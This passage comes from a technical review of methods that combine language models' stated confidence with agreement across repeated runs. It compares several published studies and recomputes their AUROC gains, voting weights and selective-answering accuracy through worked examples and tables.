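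A small inference model estimates how far each sampled answer is from contradicting the original one, on a scale from 0 to 1. This estimate gets a weight of 0.8 and exact match gets 0.2, because such models can be unreliable on answers of a single word, which would include a bare year. Suppose the original answer is 1858 and the inference model gives 1 to each matching sample and 0.1 to 1866. The matching samples score 1, and the other scores 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08. Agreement is (4 + 0.08)/5 = 0.816. If the two checks return "correct" and "not sure", they average 0.75, and the overall score is

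0.7 × 0.816 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.80

Chen and Mueller used these weights in all their experiments and recommend giving agreement more weight the less one trusts the model's self-assessment. They included the checks because a model may repeat the same nonsensical answer every time, and examining the answer separately might expose the mistake when comparing the runs would not.

*Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) presents DiNCo, a method that tests whether a model would be just as confident in other answers. Its premise is that a model tends to accept a claim it has little information about simply because the claim is in the prompt. For example, it might give 60% confidence both to the claim that Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. DiNCo therefore collects rival answers, has the model rate its confidence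 in each one separately, and divides the original rating by the total.

Suppose the model rates 1858 at 0.90, 1866 at 0.60 and 1857 at 0.30. These ratings add up to 1.80, so the normalized confidence in 1858 is 0.90/1.80 = 0.50. DiNCo averages this with the answer's consistency of 0.80 to get a final score of 0.65. If the model had rated the other two answers at only 0.05 each, the total would have been 1 and the final score 0.85, the same as the weighted sum. DiNCo never divides by less than 1, so normalizing can't raise a rating.

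An inference model weights each rival answer. If the list contains both "1866" and "the year 1866", each counts about half because they are the same answer. A rival that doesn't contradict the original answer counts for little or nothing. The normalization assumes that the bias inflates confidence in related claims by the same factor, and that the list includes the plausible rivals, since the score is too high if one is missing.

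In a test of Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions, the model's total confidence across ten candidate answers tended to be higher when its own answer was wrong, as the premise predicts. Normalization also breaks ties. Before normalization, so many wrong answers had the maximum confidence that no useful threshold could exclude more than about 76% of them. Wang and Stengel-Eskin kept consistency in the formula because the answer the model was most likely to generate was often not the one it judged most likely to be true. The two matched on only 592 of the 1,000 questions.

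### Learning the weights

A logistic regression replaces fixed weights with ones estimated from answers that someone has marked. Suppose it produced

log-odds of being correct = −6 + 5 × confidence + 4 × consistency

For the telegraph answer, the regression gives −6 + 4.5 + 3.2 = 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 85%. Unlike the fixed formulas, the regression learns from data how much weight to give each signal, and its output can be read as a probability as long as new questions resemble the marked ones.

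In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) built such a model using consistency without stated confidence. Besides repeating the prompt, they paraphrased it by translating it into French and back, shuffled its sentences, repeated sentences that contained names, and removed common words such as "the". For each kind of change, the regression received the number of distinct meanings among the replies and the average overlap in their wording. Another input measured whether parts of a longer reply contradicted each other. An operator could add stated confidence as a further input.

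An answer counted as correct when its textual similarity to the reference answer passed a threshold, so errors in this automatic marking lead to errors in the regression's weights. Labeling may take less work than it seems, though, because a regression trained on one language model's answers also worked well for other models on the same question set.

The table shows what each method needs and how it scores the telegraph answer. The call counts are for the example, and a system that uses more runs or rival answers needs more calls.

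| Method | Score for 1858 | Calls | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint filter | keep | 5 | two thresholds |
| Weighted sum | 0.85 | 5 | none |
| Mean rank | 6.5 of 10 | 5 | scores for other questions |
| Confidence-weighted agreement | 0.84 | 5 | none |
| CoCoA | 0.07 (lower is better) | 5 | token probabilities, similarity measure |
| SteerConf | 0.63 | 5 | five prompts |
| BSDetector | 0.80 | 8 | inference model |
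| DiNCo | 0.65 | 9 | inference model, rival answers |
| Logistic regression | 0.85 | 5 | marked answers |

Only the regression needs answers marked right or wrong to produce a score, but all the methods need them for choosing a sensible threshold. DiNCo can use token probabilities, where available, to find rival answers and measure confidence in them, but it also works with the model's text output alone.

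Wang and Zhang list BSDetector, SteerConf and DiNCo as methods that directly give a confidence between 0 and 1. Each method still needs its own threshold, because they can score the same answer differently. For example, a threshold of 0.75 would keep the telegraph answer under BSDetector and withhold it under the other two.

### Ties and unreadable replies

Methods that choose an answer by vote need a rule for ties. Suppose one of two runs returns 1858 with a confidence rating of 90 and the other returns 1866 with a rating of 70. Del and colleagues break ties at random, so the equal-weight score is 0.70 if they pick 1858 and 0.60 if they pick 1866. BSDetector and CoCoA don't need one because they score an answer the system has already chosen.

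Some replies have no readable rating. Del and colleagues discard any run whose answer or rating is in the wrong format and drop a question only if no valid run remains, which happened for less than 1% of questions. Losing one run matters little in a pool of ten but can change the decision in a pool of five. If the 1866 run had an unreadable rating and the program discarded the whole run, consistency would rise from 0.8 to 1 and the weighted sum from 0.85 to 0.95. Keeping the answer and ignoring only the rating would leave the weighted sum at 0.85.

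Dropping whole questions also affects the evaluation. Hobelsberger and colleagues aimed for 500 questions in each of their multi-run tests of stated confidence, but on the mathematics set GSM8K, automatic filtering left 462 in one test and 468 in the other. If the lost questions were harder than average, the results make the method look better than it is. A working system would still have to respond to those questions, so an evaluation of selective answering should count them as withheld and include them in the total when calculating coverage.

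### Choosing an answer within a question

All the scores so far can help decide which questions to answer. Confidence can also help decide which answer to give, by changing the vote among the runs. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, call their version confidence-informed self-consistency, or CISC. Each run gets a weight

w_i = exp(c_i/T) / Σ exp(c_j/T)

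where c_i is its confidence, and the answer with the largest total weight wins. T controls how much confidence matters, and is separate from the temperature that controls how varied the runs are. With T = 0.5, the four runs for 1858 have 86% of the weight.

Weighting the vote by confidence matters more when the runs disagree. Suppose three runs return 1866 with a confidence of 0.60 each and two return 1858 with 0.95 each. An ordinary vote picks 1866. CISC gives each run an unnormalized weight of e^(confidence/T) and picks the answer with the largest total. With T = 1, the totals are 3 × e^0.60 = 5.5 for 1866 and 2 × e^0.95 = 5.2 for 1858, so 1866 still wins. With T = 0.5, they are 10.0 and 13.4, so 1858 wins. A very large T reproduces the ordinary vote, while a T near zero returns the answer from the most confident run. Taubenfeld and colleagues set T separately for each model and type of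 confidence on a held-out tenth of the questions, so CISC needs some answers already marked right or wrong.

Even a modest ability to recognize right answers can save many runs. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, an unweighted majority vote needs about 40 runs to be right 90% of the time. If each right answer counted as two votes, fewer than ten runs would be enough.

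Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models on four sets of reasoning questions and measured how many runs an ordinary vote needed to match the accuracy of CISC with ten runs. The last column shows within-question discrimination, their term for how often a right reply had higher confidence than a wrong reply to the same question.

| Source of confidence | Runs an ordinary vote needed | Calibration error after rescaling | Within-question discrimination |
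|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 11.1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 14.4 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Probability of the whole reply | 14.6 | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| P(True) | 18.6 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

P(True), which requires token probabilities, reduced the number of runs needed by 46%, and text-only ratings from 0 to 100 reduced it by 30%. With the number of runs fixed at ten, the relative gains in accuracy over the ordinary vote were small, at 1.1% and 0.4% respectively. The 0-or-1 rating was the best calibrated but the least useful for voting.

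Well-calibrated confidence can fail to improve a vote among repeated answers, because calibration is measured across different questions, while a vote chooses among answers to the same question. Taubenfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and whose confidence is always 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and, with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, has an AUROC of 0.95, so it is very good for choosing which questions to answer. But every answer to a given question gets the same confidence, so weighting the votes by confidence doesn't change the result.

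CISC's weights, by contrast, don't reflect the overall level of confidence. If all five telegraph ratings fell by 50 points, to 40, 35, 20, 45 and 40, the weights would stay the same and 1858 would still have 86% of the vote, but the weighted sum would drop from 0.85 to 0.60. This doesn't matter for a vote, but when selecting which answers to accept, the overall level may be the main evidence that a question is too hard. An operator can choose the answer by weighted vote and then score it with the original ratings.

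Using the majority answer from several runs instead of a single run's answer changes accuracy before any answers are filtered out. In Hobelsberger and colleagues' GSM8K tests of stated confidence, accuracy was 65% with one run and 78% with a majority vote over five runs, although the two tests used different numbers of questions. Higher accuracy among the kept answers could therefore come from the voting rather than from better filtering.

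### Stopping early

Confidence-guided early stopping, or *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025), determines after each run whether to do another. It treats each confidence c as the probability that the run's answer is right and divides the remaining 1 − c equally among the other candidate answers. A candidate's score is the product of the probabilities it received in all the runs so far, rescaled so that the candidates' scores sum to 1. Sampling stops when one score reaches a threshold γ or the budget runs out.

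With γ = 0.95 and the telegraph runs taken in order, the first run gives scores of 0.90 for 1858 and 0.10 for an "other" category. Since 0.90 is below γ, the program continues. After the second run, the products are 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765 for 1858 and 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 for "other". The share for 1858 is 0.765/0.780 = 0.98, which is above γ, so the program stops sampling. It skips the remaining three runs and therefore never samples the answer 1866.

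Across five sets of reasoning questions, Aghazadeh and colleagues cut the average number of runs from 16.0 to 6.7, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of the ordinary vote. The confidence values can come from token probabilities or from a separate model trained to judge replies. If these values were exactly right and the method's other assumptions held, an answer that reached γ would be wrong with probability at most 1 − γ. For imperfect values, they prove only that the method settles on the right answer as the number of runs grows, provided that the values favor the right answer on average.

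Stated ratings fall far short of the stricter conditions. Two agreeing runs rated at 90 give a score of 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, and all five telegraph runs give 1858 a score above 0.9999. Multiplying the ratings treats each run as independent evidence about the right answer, even though runs can share a mistake. If a model nearly always rates itself at 90 or higher, sampling with γ = 0.95 would often stop as soon as the first two answers match.

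CGES returns its leading answer even when no candidate reaches γ, so the threshold affects how many runs the system makes but not which questions it answers. Aghazadeh and colleagues leave the option of withholding an answer to future work. An operator who adds a consistency filter afterwards also has a problem, because the number of runs varies between questions. The telegraph answer has a consistency of 1 after two runs and 0.8 after five, so a filter that required unanimity would keep it only because sampling stopped early.

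## How much does the combination gain over the better single signal?

In the largest study, combining the two signals raises AUROC by about three to six points (on a 100-point scale, as throughout this section) when the number of runs is equal. The study's headline figure for mathematics is higher, at 12.9 points, mainly because it compares two runs with one and because one small set of problems strongly affects the average. Other comparisons found smaller gains, and some found losses.

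### Two runs in the Tartu study

Del and colleagues, at the University of Tartu, tested three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They used about 13,600 questions across 17 tasks: three in mathematics, eight in science, engineering and related subjects (STEM), and six in what they call humanities, which includes law, business and psychology. Most questions came from MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test.

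Each reply could use up to 60,000 tokens. The AUROC for each number of runs is an average over repeated draws of that many replies per question from the ten generated. The table gives the averages of these AUROCs across models and tasks. "Sum" is the equally weighted sum of consistency and mean confidence.

| Signal | Runs | Mathematics | STEM | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
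| Confidence | 2 | 73.4 | 75.8 | 70.4 |
| Confidence | 8 | 81.4 | 78.3 | 72.6 |
| Consistency | 2 | 70.6 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| Consistency | 8 | 79.4 | 75.5 | 71.3 |
| Sum | 2 | 84.2 | 80.2 | 74.9 |
| Sum | 8 | 88.4 | 82.0 | 77.0 |

With two runs, the sum beats a single confidence rating by 12.9 points in mathematics and by 6.4 points in each of the other two groups. On these averages, it also beats either signal alone with eight runs. Del and colleagues therefore recommend running the model twice and combining the signals, rather than using more runs for one signal.

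Having the model answer a second time independently helped much more than having it rate its first answer in a second pass. In mathematics, the best version of this self-rating scored about ten points below the sum.

### The gain at equal cost

A single rating is a weak baseline because it uses one run, while the combination uses two. Averaging two ratings raises AUROC from 71.3 to 73.4 in mathematics, so consistency accounts for the other 10.8 points of the combination's 12.9-point gain. Consistency accounts for 4.4 of the 6.4 points gained in STEM and for 4.5 points in the humanities.

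Even 10.8 overstates what an operator would gain in mathematics. The average there covers only three tasks, and one of them is a set of 60 problems from AIME, an American competition for secondary school students. On AIME, two-run confidence had an AUROC of 67.2 and consistency had 82.6. Anyone who had checked both signals on that task would have used consistency. The fair baseline is therefore the better signal on each task:

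| Mathematics task | Confidence, 2 runs | Consistency, 2 runs | Sum, 2 runs | Gain over the better signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro Math | 81.1 | 66.1 | 85.5 | 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 71.9 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 5.8 |
| AIME | 67.2 | 82.6 | 89.5 | 6.9 |

The average gain is 5.7 points, about half of 10.8. The AIME figures are also very noisy. With two runs, gpt-oss-20b got 95.8% of the 60 problems right, so it made between two and three errors on average. Its AUROC for confidence was 56.2, with a standard deviation of 23.2 across draws. Del and colleagues note that a simpler request for confidence worked substantially better on AIME, so part of the apparent gain from consistency there may come from a poorly suited prompt.

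The same calculation gives an average gain of 4.4 points in STEM and 4.0 in the humanities. Mathematics still gains more, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline figures. Across all 17 tasks, the gain from the sum with two runs averages 4.5 points and ranges from 3.1 to 6.9.

Summing the two signals gives a moderate, consistent gain over the better one. With two runs, the sum beats both single signals in all 51 model-task pairs. With eight runs, it wins in 48, ties in one, and loses slightly in two, both on GPQA Diamond. The average gain with eight runs is 3.6 points.

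The published margins of error probably make these results look more precise than they are. They reflect new draws of replies to the same questions, not new questions. Any two draws of eight replies from the same ten also share at least six, so the AUROC can't change much between draws. This makes differences of a point or two between tasks less reliable, but it doesn't threaten the overall finding, since the gain appears in so many tasks.

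### When a tie creates the error

Because Del and colleagues pick an answer at random when two runs differ, disagreement partly creates the errors it predicts.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally hard questions twice each. Every question has two possible answers, and each run independently has a 70% chance of giving the right one. Both runs will be right on about 490 questions and wrong on about 90, and they will disagree on about 420. When they disagree, the system picks one of the two answers at random and is right half the time, so it ends up with about 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. The runs agreed on 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which gives agreement an AUROC of 70 even though the questions are equally hard.

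In this example, agreement detects errors caused by an unlucky draw. If the system delivered the majority answer from many runs instead, it would be right on nearly every question, and disagreement between two of those runs would be a false alarm. The AUROC is valid for a system that delivers one of two sampled answers, but it measures how well agreement detects errors that more voting would have prevented.

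The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how many errors came from an unlucky draw. Voting over eight runs instead of using one raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.9% in mathematics, from 79.1% to 81.0% in STEM and from 65.9% to 67.7% in the humanities. This removed a net 22% of the errors in mathematics, 9% in STEM and 5% in the humanities. The share of errors due to an unlucky draw is probably higher, because voting also turns some right answers into wrong ones. These errors were most common in mathematics, which may help explain why the two-run sum did best there.

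Random choice can't explain the whole gain, since ties are much rarer with eight runs and the sum still adds 3.6 points on average. But random choice makes two-run results hard to apply to a system that picks its answer another way, such as by taking the reply with the higher confidence rating. That system would make different errors, and disagreement might predict them less well.

### Two combined runs against eight ratings

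The claim that two runs with both signals combined beat eight runs of a single signal is also weaker than it looks. When the comparison uses the better single signal for each task, the claim holds in 14 of the 17 tasks and fails on AIME, law and GPQA Diamond. In mathematics without AIME, the two-run sum averages 81.6 and eight-run confidence averages 81.2, which is practically a tie.

The two methods also score different answers. Taking the majority answer from eight runs removes some of the errors that are easiest to detect. The remaining errors are harder to detect, which tends to lower AUROC even as accuracy rises.

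AUROC alone can't show which method gives more accurate answers to someone who keeps, say, 80% of them, because it doesn't account for accuracy before selection. Del and colleagues don't report accuracy at a chosen coverage, but we can estimate it roughly by assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. On the average mathematics figures, the two-run sum starts from an accuracy of 89.6% and has an AUROC of 84.2, which gives a selective accuracy of about 95.4% at 80% coverage. Eight-run confidence starts from 91.9% and has an AUROC of 81.4, which gives about 96.1%. By this estimate, eight-run confidence gives slightly more accurate answers despite its lower AUROC, but it needs four times as many runs. When the sum and the single signals use the same number of runs, they score the same answers and so start from the same accuracy.

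### Weights and rank correlation

The choice of weights hardly matters with two runs, for the reasons given in the previous section. Del and colleagues found the same with five and eight runs, where consistency varies in smaller steps. This is likely because many questions still have unanimous answers. Confidence alone ranks those questions unless all the weight is on consistency, so changing the weight mainly affects questions on which the runs disagree.

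The combination is insensitive to the exact weights, so an operator without marked answers can use equal weights and probably lose little. This holds only when both signals are fairly informative.

Del and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how much the two signals overlap. In its simplest form, this is the share of question pairs that the signals put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. The correlation rose with the number of runs and was lower in mathematics than in the other subjects. Since the sum gained most where the correlation was lower, in mathematics and with few runs, they conclude that confidence and consistency capture different information at first and converge as runs are added.

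Much of this pattern could arise because the consistency score is coarse. With two runs, it has only two possible values. If the runs agree on 90% of questions and every question has a different confidence rating, Kendall's correlation between the two signals can't exceed about 0.42, even with the usual correction for ties. If the runs agree on 75%, the limit is 0.61. The limit is lower where the model is more often consistent, and it rises with more runs because consistency can then take more values. Both trends would appear to some extent even if the signals measured the same thing.

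The gain from combining confidence and consistency doesn't follow the correlation between them very closely. As the number of runs increased from two to eight, the correlation rose throughout, but the gain over the better signal on each task fell only from 4.5 to 3.6 points. A low correlation can mean that the second signal adds information or that one signal is noisy, and two runs give a very noisy measure of consistency.

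The study's ranking of the signals may be specific to models that reason at length. Del and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b with high and low reasoning effort and compared the results at equal token counts on mathematics, physics and psychology. Consistency was much weaker with high effort, while confidence stayed strong. When a model reasons at length, it may already consider and reject the alternative answers that would otherwise show up as disagreement between shorter replies. The size of the gain might therefore differ for models that don't reason at length, where consistency is the stronger signal.

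### Ultrasound cases

A radiology study used more capable models but far fewer questions. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o on 94 multiple-choice quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case included an ultrasound image, and many also included other scans. The models answered every case 20 times at a temperature of 1.0 and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The majority answer was right in 72% of cases for Gemini 3 Pro, 68% for GPT-5, 55% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 47% for GPT-4o. The median human accuracy per case was 59%.

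The Top Weighted Score combines the two signals by multiplying an answer's share of the runs by its mean confidence rating and taking the highest product among the options. An answer that appears in 12 of 20 runs with a mean rating of 80 gives a product of 48. The study compared this score with the first rating, the mean rating for the majority answer, that answer's share of the runs, and a measure based on the entropy of all the answers.

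| Model | First rating | Mean rating | Majority share | Entropy measure | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 66.1 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 65.9 | 74.0 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.7 | 59.2 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 62.9 |

The combination had the highest AUROC for three of the four models, beating the best single measure by 3.6 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.2 for GPT-4o and 1.2 for GPT-5. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the combination scored 3.0 points below the first rating. Those two scores are not fully comparable, because the first rating predicts whether the first answer is right and the other measures apply to an answer chosen from all 20 runs. Among the measures that use all the runs, the combination also scored highest for Claude, by half a point.

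None of these leads is established. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% confidence interval runs from 73.1 to 92.0 for the combination and from 68.2 to 89.7 for the majority share. The combination is calculated partly from the majority share, so the two scores share most of their sampling errors, and the difference between them is more certain than either score. But even if those errors had a correlation of 0.9, the interval for the difference would run from about −1 to 8 points, which includes zero.

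Han and colleagues emphasize that the combination was the only measure with a statistically significant correlation with correctness in all four models. This claim depends on GPT-4o, where the correlation was 0.22 for the combination (p = 0.03) and 0.18 for the first rating (p = 0.08). Having one p-value below 0.05 and the other slightly above it doesn't show that the two measures differ. Han and colleagues also contradict the claim in their analysis by number of runs, where they describe every correlation for GPT-4o as non-significant, whatever the number of runs.

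The result for Gemini 3 Pro also depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs, the combination's correlation with correctness was 0.52, compared with 0.50 for the majority share. With five runs, the combination had the lower correlation, at 0.32 compared with 0.35. With 15 runs, it was 0.46, while the two consistency measures had correlations of 0.51 to 0.52. Han and colleagues devised the combined score after seeing the data and evaluated it on the same 94 cases, which they acknowledge may have favoured it.

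The combination had the lowest calibration error for GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. For GPT-5 it was 0.098, compared with 0.140 for the entropy measure and 0.172 for the mean rating. This is weak evidence that each signal adds information the other lacks, because the combination is the product of two numbers below 1 and so is always smaller than either. When both signals are too high, the product will usually be closer to the true accuracy, even if the second signal doesn't improve the ranking of answers.

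Averaging ratings had a different effect than in the Tartu study, raising AUROC for Gemini 3 Pro but lowering it by six or seven points for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Han and colleagues suspect that the first ratings did well partly by chance, which is plausible with 94 cases. They also found that about ten runs were enough for stable results. Ten runs of GPT-5 took nearly 16 minutes per case on average, and 20 took almost half an hour, so a combination that needs many runs is unattractive for urgent readings.

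### Where the hybrids win and lose

In a comparison published in June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested the combined methods from the previous section against strong versions of each signal. It covered 24 methods and four models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini). Three of the question sets required free-text answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that require facts from more than one source) and CoQA (questions in a conversation). Each had 500 questions, and methods that needed repeated answers used five runs. The table shows mean AUROC and calibration error across the 12 combinations of model and question set.

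| Method | Type | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence rating, one run | Confidence | 72.2 | 0.235 |
| Probabilities for several answers, one run | Confidence | 77.1 | 0.141 |
| Plain confidence rating, five runs | Confidence | 80.8 | 0.121 |
| Probabilities for several answers, five runs | Confidence | 82.5 | 0.086 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Consistency | 78.3 | 0.151 |
| BSDetector | Combined | 77.6 | 0.173 |
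| DiNCo | Combined | 81.7 | 0.127 |
| SteerConf | Combined | 82.6 | 0.162 |

SteerConf has the highest average AUROC, but it leads the five-run probability method by only 0.1 points. SelfCheckGPT, the best of the 11 methods based only on sampled answers, checks whether the samples contradict the answer being scored. Wang and Zhang give no confidence intervals for these averages. With 500 questions, the AUROC for one model and question set typically has a standard error of about two points, so an average difference of 0.1 is no evidence of an advantage.

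The two methods nearly tie on average, but individual results differ widely in both directions. SteerConf beats the five-run probability method in six of the 12 combinations of model and question set and loses in the other six. On TriviaQA it is more than five points ahead for each of the Qwen models, but six points behind for DeepSeek-V3.2 and nine behind for GPT-5-mini. Averaged over the three question sets, it leads by about two points for the Qwen models and trails by one to two for the other two. SteerConf did best on HotpotQA, while DiNCo had the highest average AUROC on CoQA.

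SteerConf also gave some correct answers confidence scores that were far too low. On CoQA, GPT-5-mini was right 96% of the time under SteerConf, but the calibration error was 0.44. Wang and Zhang suggest that this model responds too strongly to the most cautious of SteerConf's five prompts. The low scores would be harmless if an operator set a threshold for this model alone, but a threshold chosen on another model would reject many correct answers.

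BSDetector gained nothing over the best consistency method, SelfCheckGPT. Its AUROC was 0.7 points lower when both scored the same low-temperature answers. The comparison favors SelfCheckGPT, which was picked after the fact as the best of 11 methods, and BSDetector did beat semantic entropy by 1.5 points. But BSDetector's extra questions about whether the answer was correct added little beyond a good measure of consistency.

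The five-run confidence methods probably also reflect consistency, though, so this comparison may understate the value of combining signals. Wang and Zhang group the replies by meaning and average the confidence within each group. They write that a few inconsistent replies can noticeably lower this average. That would happen if runs with a different answer counted as zero confidence for the group, which would make the score consistency multiplied by mean confidence, much like the radiology score. The improvement from one run to five is also large, at 8.6 points for the plain rating, compared with about four points outside mathematics in the Tartu study, where the mean rating excludes the other answers.

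If so, the two nearly tied methods are different ways of combining the signals, and both beat consistency alone by about four points. We can't tell from the original comparison, because it doesn't report the mean rating for the chosen answer separately from agreement. It does show that a better confidence prompt can help as much as combining signals. Asking for probabilities for several answers instead of a plain rating added five points in a single run, more than the average gain from combining signals in the Tartu study. On TruthfulQA, where the answer options were given, methods that compared those options had the clearest advantage.

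### Other partners for consistency

Hobelsberger and colleagues were more favourable to hybrids in their October 2025 comparison, judging CoCoA the most reliable method overall, ahead of stated confidence, token probability and consistency used alone. But CoCoA combines consistency with token probability, so this result supports combining signals in general and gives little evidence on whether combining consistency with stated confidence helps.

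Stated confidence also remained useful over more runs than the internal-state reading that *Unsure but Certain* combined with consistency. That reading stopped helping once there were three or more runs, while in the Tartu study most of the gain remained at eight runs. This may be because averaging over more runs improves stated confidence but not a fixed reading of one internal state.

### Added value by study

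The table gives the difference in AUROC points between each combination and the best single signal in the same study. For the Tartu study, the single-signal figure is the better signal's score on each task, averaged over the tasks. For the June 2026 comparison, the best single signal is the five-run probability method, which may itself include agreement.

| Study | Task | Models | Runs | Best single signal | Combination | Difference | Uncertainty |
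|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del and colleagues | Mathematics | 3 reasoning models | 2 | 78.5 | 84.2 | +5.7 | SD of the combination 1.9, same questions |
| Del and colleagues | Mathematics | 3 reasoning models | 8 | 84.1 | 88.4 | +4.3 | SD 0.9, same questions |
| Del and colleagues | STEM | 3 reasoning models | 2 | 75.8 | 80.2 | +4.4 | SD 0.3, same questions |
| Del and colleagues | STEM | 3 reasoning models | 8 | 78.5 | 82.0 | +3.5 | SD 0.2, same questions |
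| Del and colleagues | Humanities | 3 reasoning models | 2 | 70.9 | 74.9 | +4.0 | SD 0.3, same questions |
| Del and colleagues | Humanities | 3 reasoning models | 8 | 73.8 | 77.0 | +3.2 | SD 0.2, same questions |
| Han and colleagues | Ultrasound cases | Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 79.0 | 82.6 | +3.6 | 95% interval of the combination 73.1–92.0 |
| Han and colleagues | Ultrasound cases | GPT-5 | 20 | 75.5 | 76.7 | +1.2 | 66.8–86.6 |
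| Han and colleagues | Ultrasound cases | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20 | 70.6 | 67.6 | −3.0 | 56.8–78.5 |
| Han and colleagues | Ultrasound cases | GPT-4o | 20 | 59.7 | 62.9 | +3.2 | 50.9–74.9 |
| Wang and Zhang | Free-text questions | 4 models, SteerConf | 5 | 82.5 | 82.6 | +0.1 | none given |
| Wang and Zhang | Free-text questions | 4 models, DiNCo | 5, plus extra calls | 82.5 | 81.7 | −0.9 | none given |
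| Wang and Zhang | Free-text questions | 4 models, BSDetector | 5, plus extra calls | 82.5 | 77.6 | −4.9 | none given |

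## How much accuracy is gained for the questions left unanswered?

Withholding some answers usually raises the accuracy of the rest by a few percentage points, and most of the gain comes from the first answers withheld. In an April 2026 study of 20 models, described below, 14 had confidence judgements that passed a basic quality check. For those 14, withholding the least confident fifth of answers raised accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and withholding the least confident half raised it by 3.6. Gains can be much larger when the model starts out less accurate, but some methods of choosing which answers to withhold lower accuracy.

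### Stricter filters keep fewer answers, not always better ones

A joint filter can never keep more answers than either of its thresholds would keep alone, and adding another condition can never increase the number kept. If five conditions each pass 80% of the answers, together they pass 80% if they all reject the same answers, but only about 33% if they are independent.

Leaving questions unanswered raises accuracy only if the removed answers have a higher error rate than the rest. Otherwise, accuracy stays the same or falls. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that raising the score required to keep an answer never lowers accuracy if the score is the true log-odds of being right, but the scores used in practice have no such guarantee.

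*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks one of the options it receives and returns a probability for each. Raising the threshold for keeping a judgement from 0.70 to 0.95 increased accuracy on all three tasks, but the share of judgements kept varied widely. When Jev checked whether answers were right, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 99.2% with 28% of the judgements kept. When it rated responses, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 69.3% with only 1.7% kept.

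Selecting answers by agreement can still leave many errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) kept an answer only if four different models agreed on it, a stricter test than agreement across repeated runs of one model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 95.6% to 99.5% while leaving 15% of the questions unanswered. But unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time on GPQA and 70% on MMLU-Pro, because the models shared errors.

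A strict threshold can also leave too few answers to measure accuracy well. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), one filter with a threshold of 0.65 kept 21% of the answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and 63% of the kept answers were wrong. At 0.85, it kept only one answer, which was also wrong.

### Twenty models that could keep or withdraw an answer

In the April 2026 study, *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), each model answered 524 items and chose KEEP or WITHDRAW, and BET or NO BET, for each answer. Cacioli combined the two choices into a score from 0 (WITHDRAW and NO BET) to 3 (KEEP and BET). This score is a coarse measure of self-rated confidence, and the study used no percentage ratings or repeated runs. The table shows six of the models.

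| Model | All answers | 80% kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.7% | 95.5% | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.0% | 95.4% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.3% | 81.7% | 79.3% | 71.0% |

At 30% coverage, Sonnet 4.6 reached 98.7% accuracy. Its errors fell from 38 among 524 answers to 14 among the top 420 and 2 among the top 158. The first cut removed 24 errors and 80 right answers, or about three right answers per error. Filtering discards more right answers per error when few errors remain, and the cuts from 420 to 158 removed only 12 more errors and 250 right answers, or about 21 per error.

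Gemini 3.1 Pro chose KEEP for 97% of its answers, and those were no more accurate than the ones it withdrew. DeepSeek-R1 kept only 18% of its answers, and 25% of those were right, compared with 98.6% of the withdrawn ones. Its accuracy fell to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%. If the pattern held on new questions, an operator could reverse the rule and keep the withdrawn answers, for 98.6% accuracy at 82% coverage. That would be risky because the reversal may come from one kind of task. Cacioli's breakdown has an AUROC for R1 in only two of the six task groups, and it was 0.50 in one and zero in the other.

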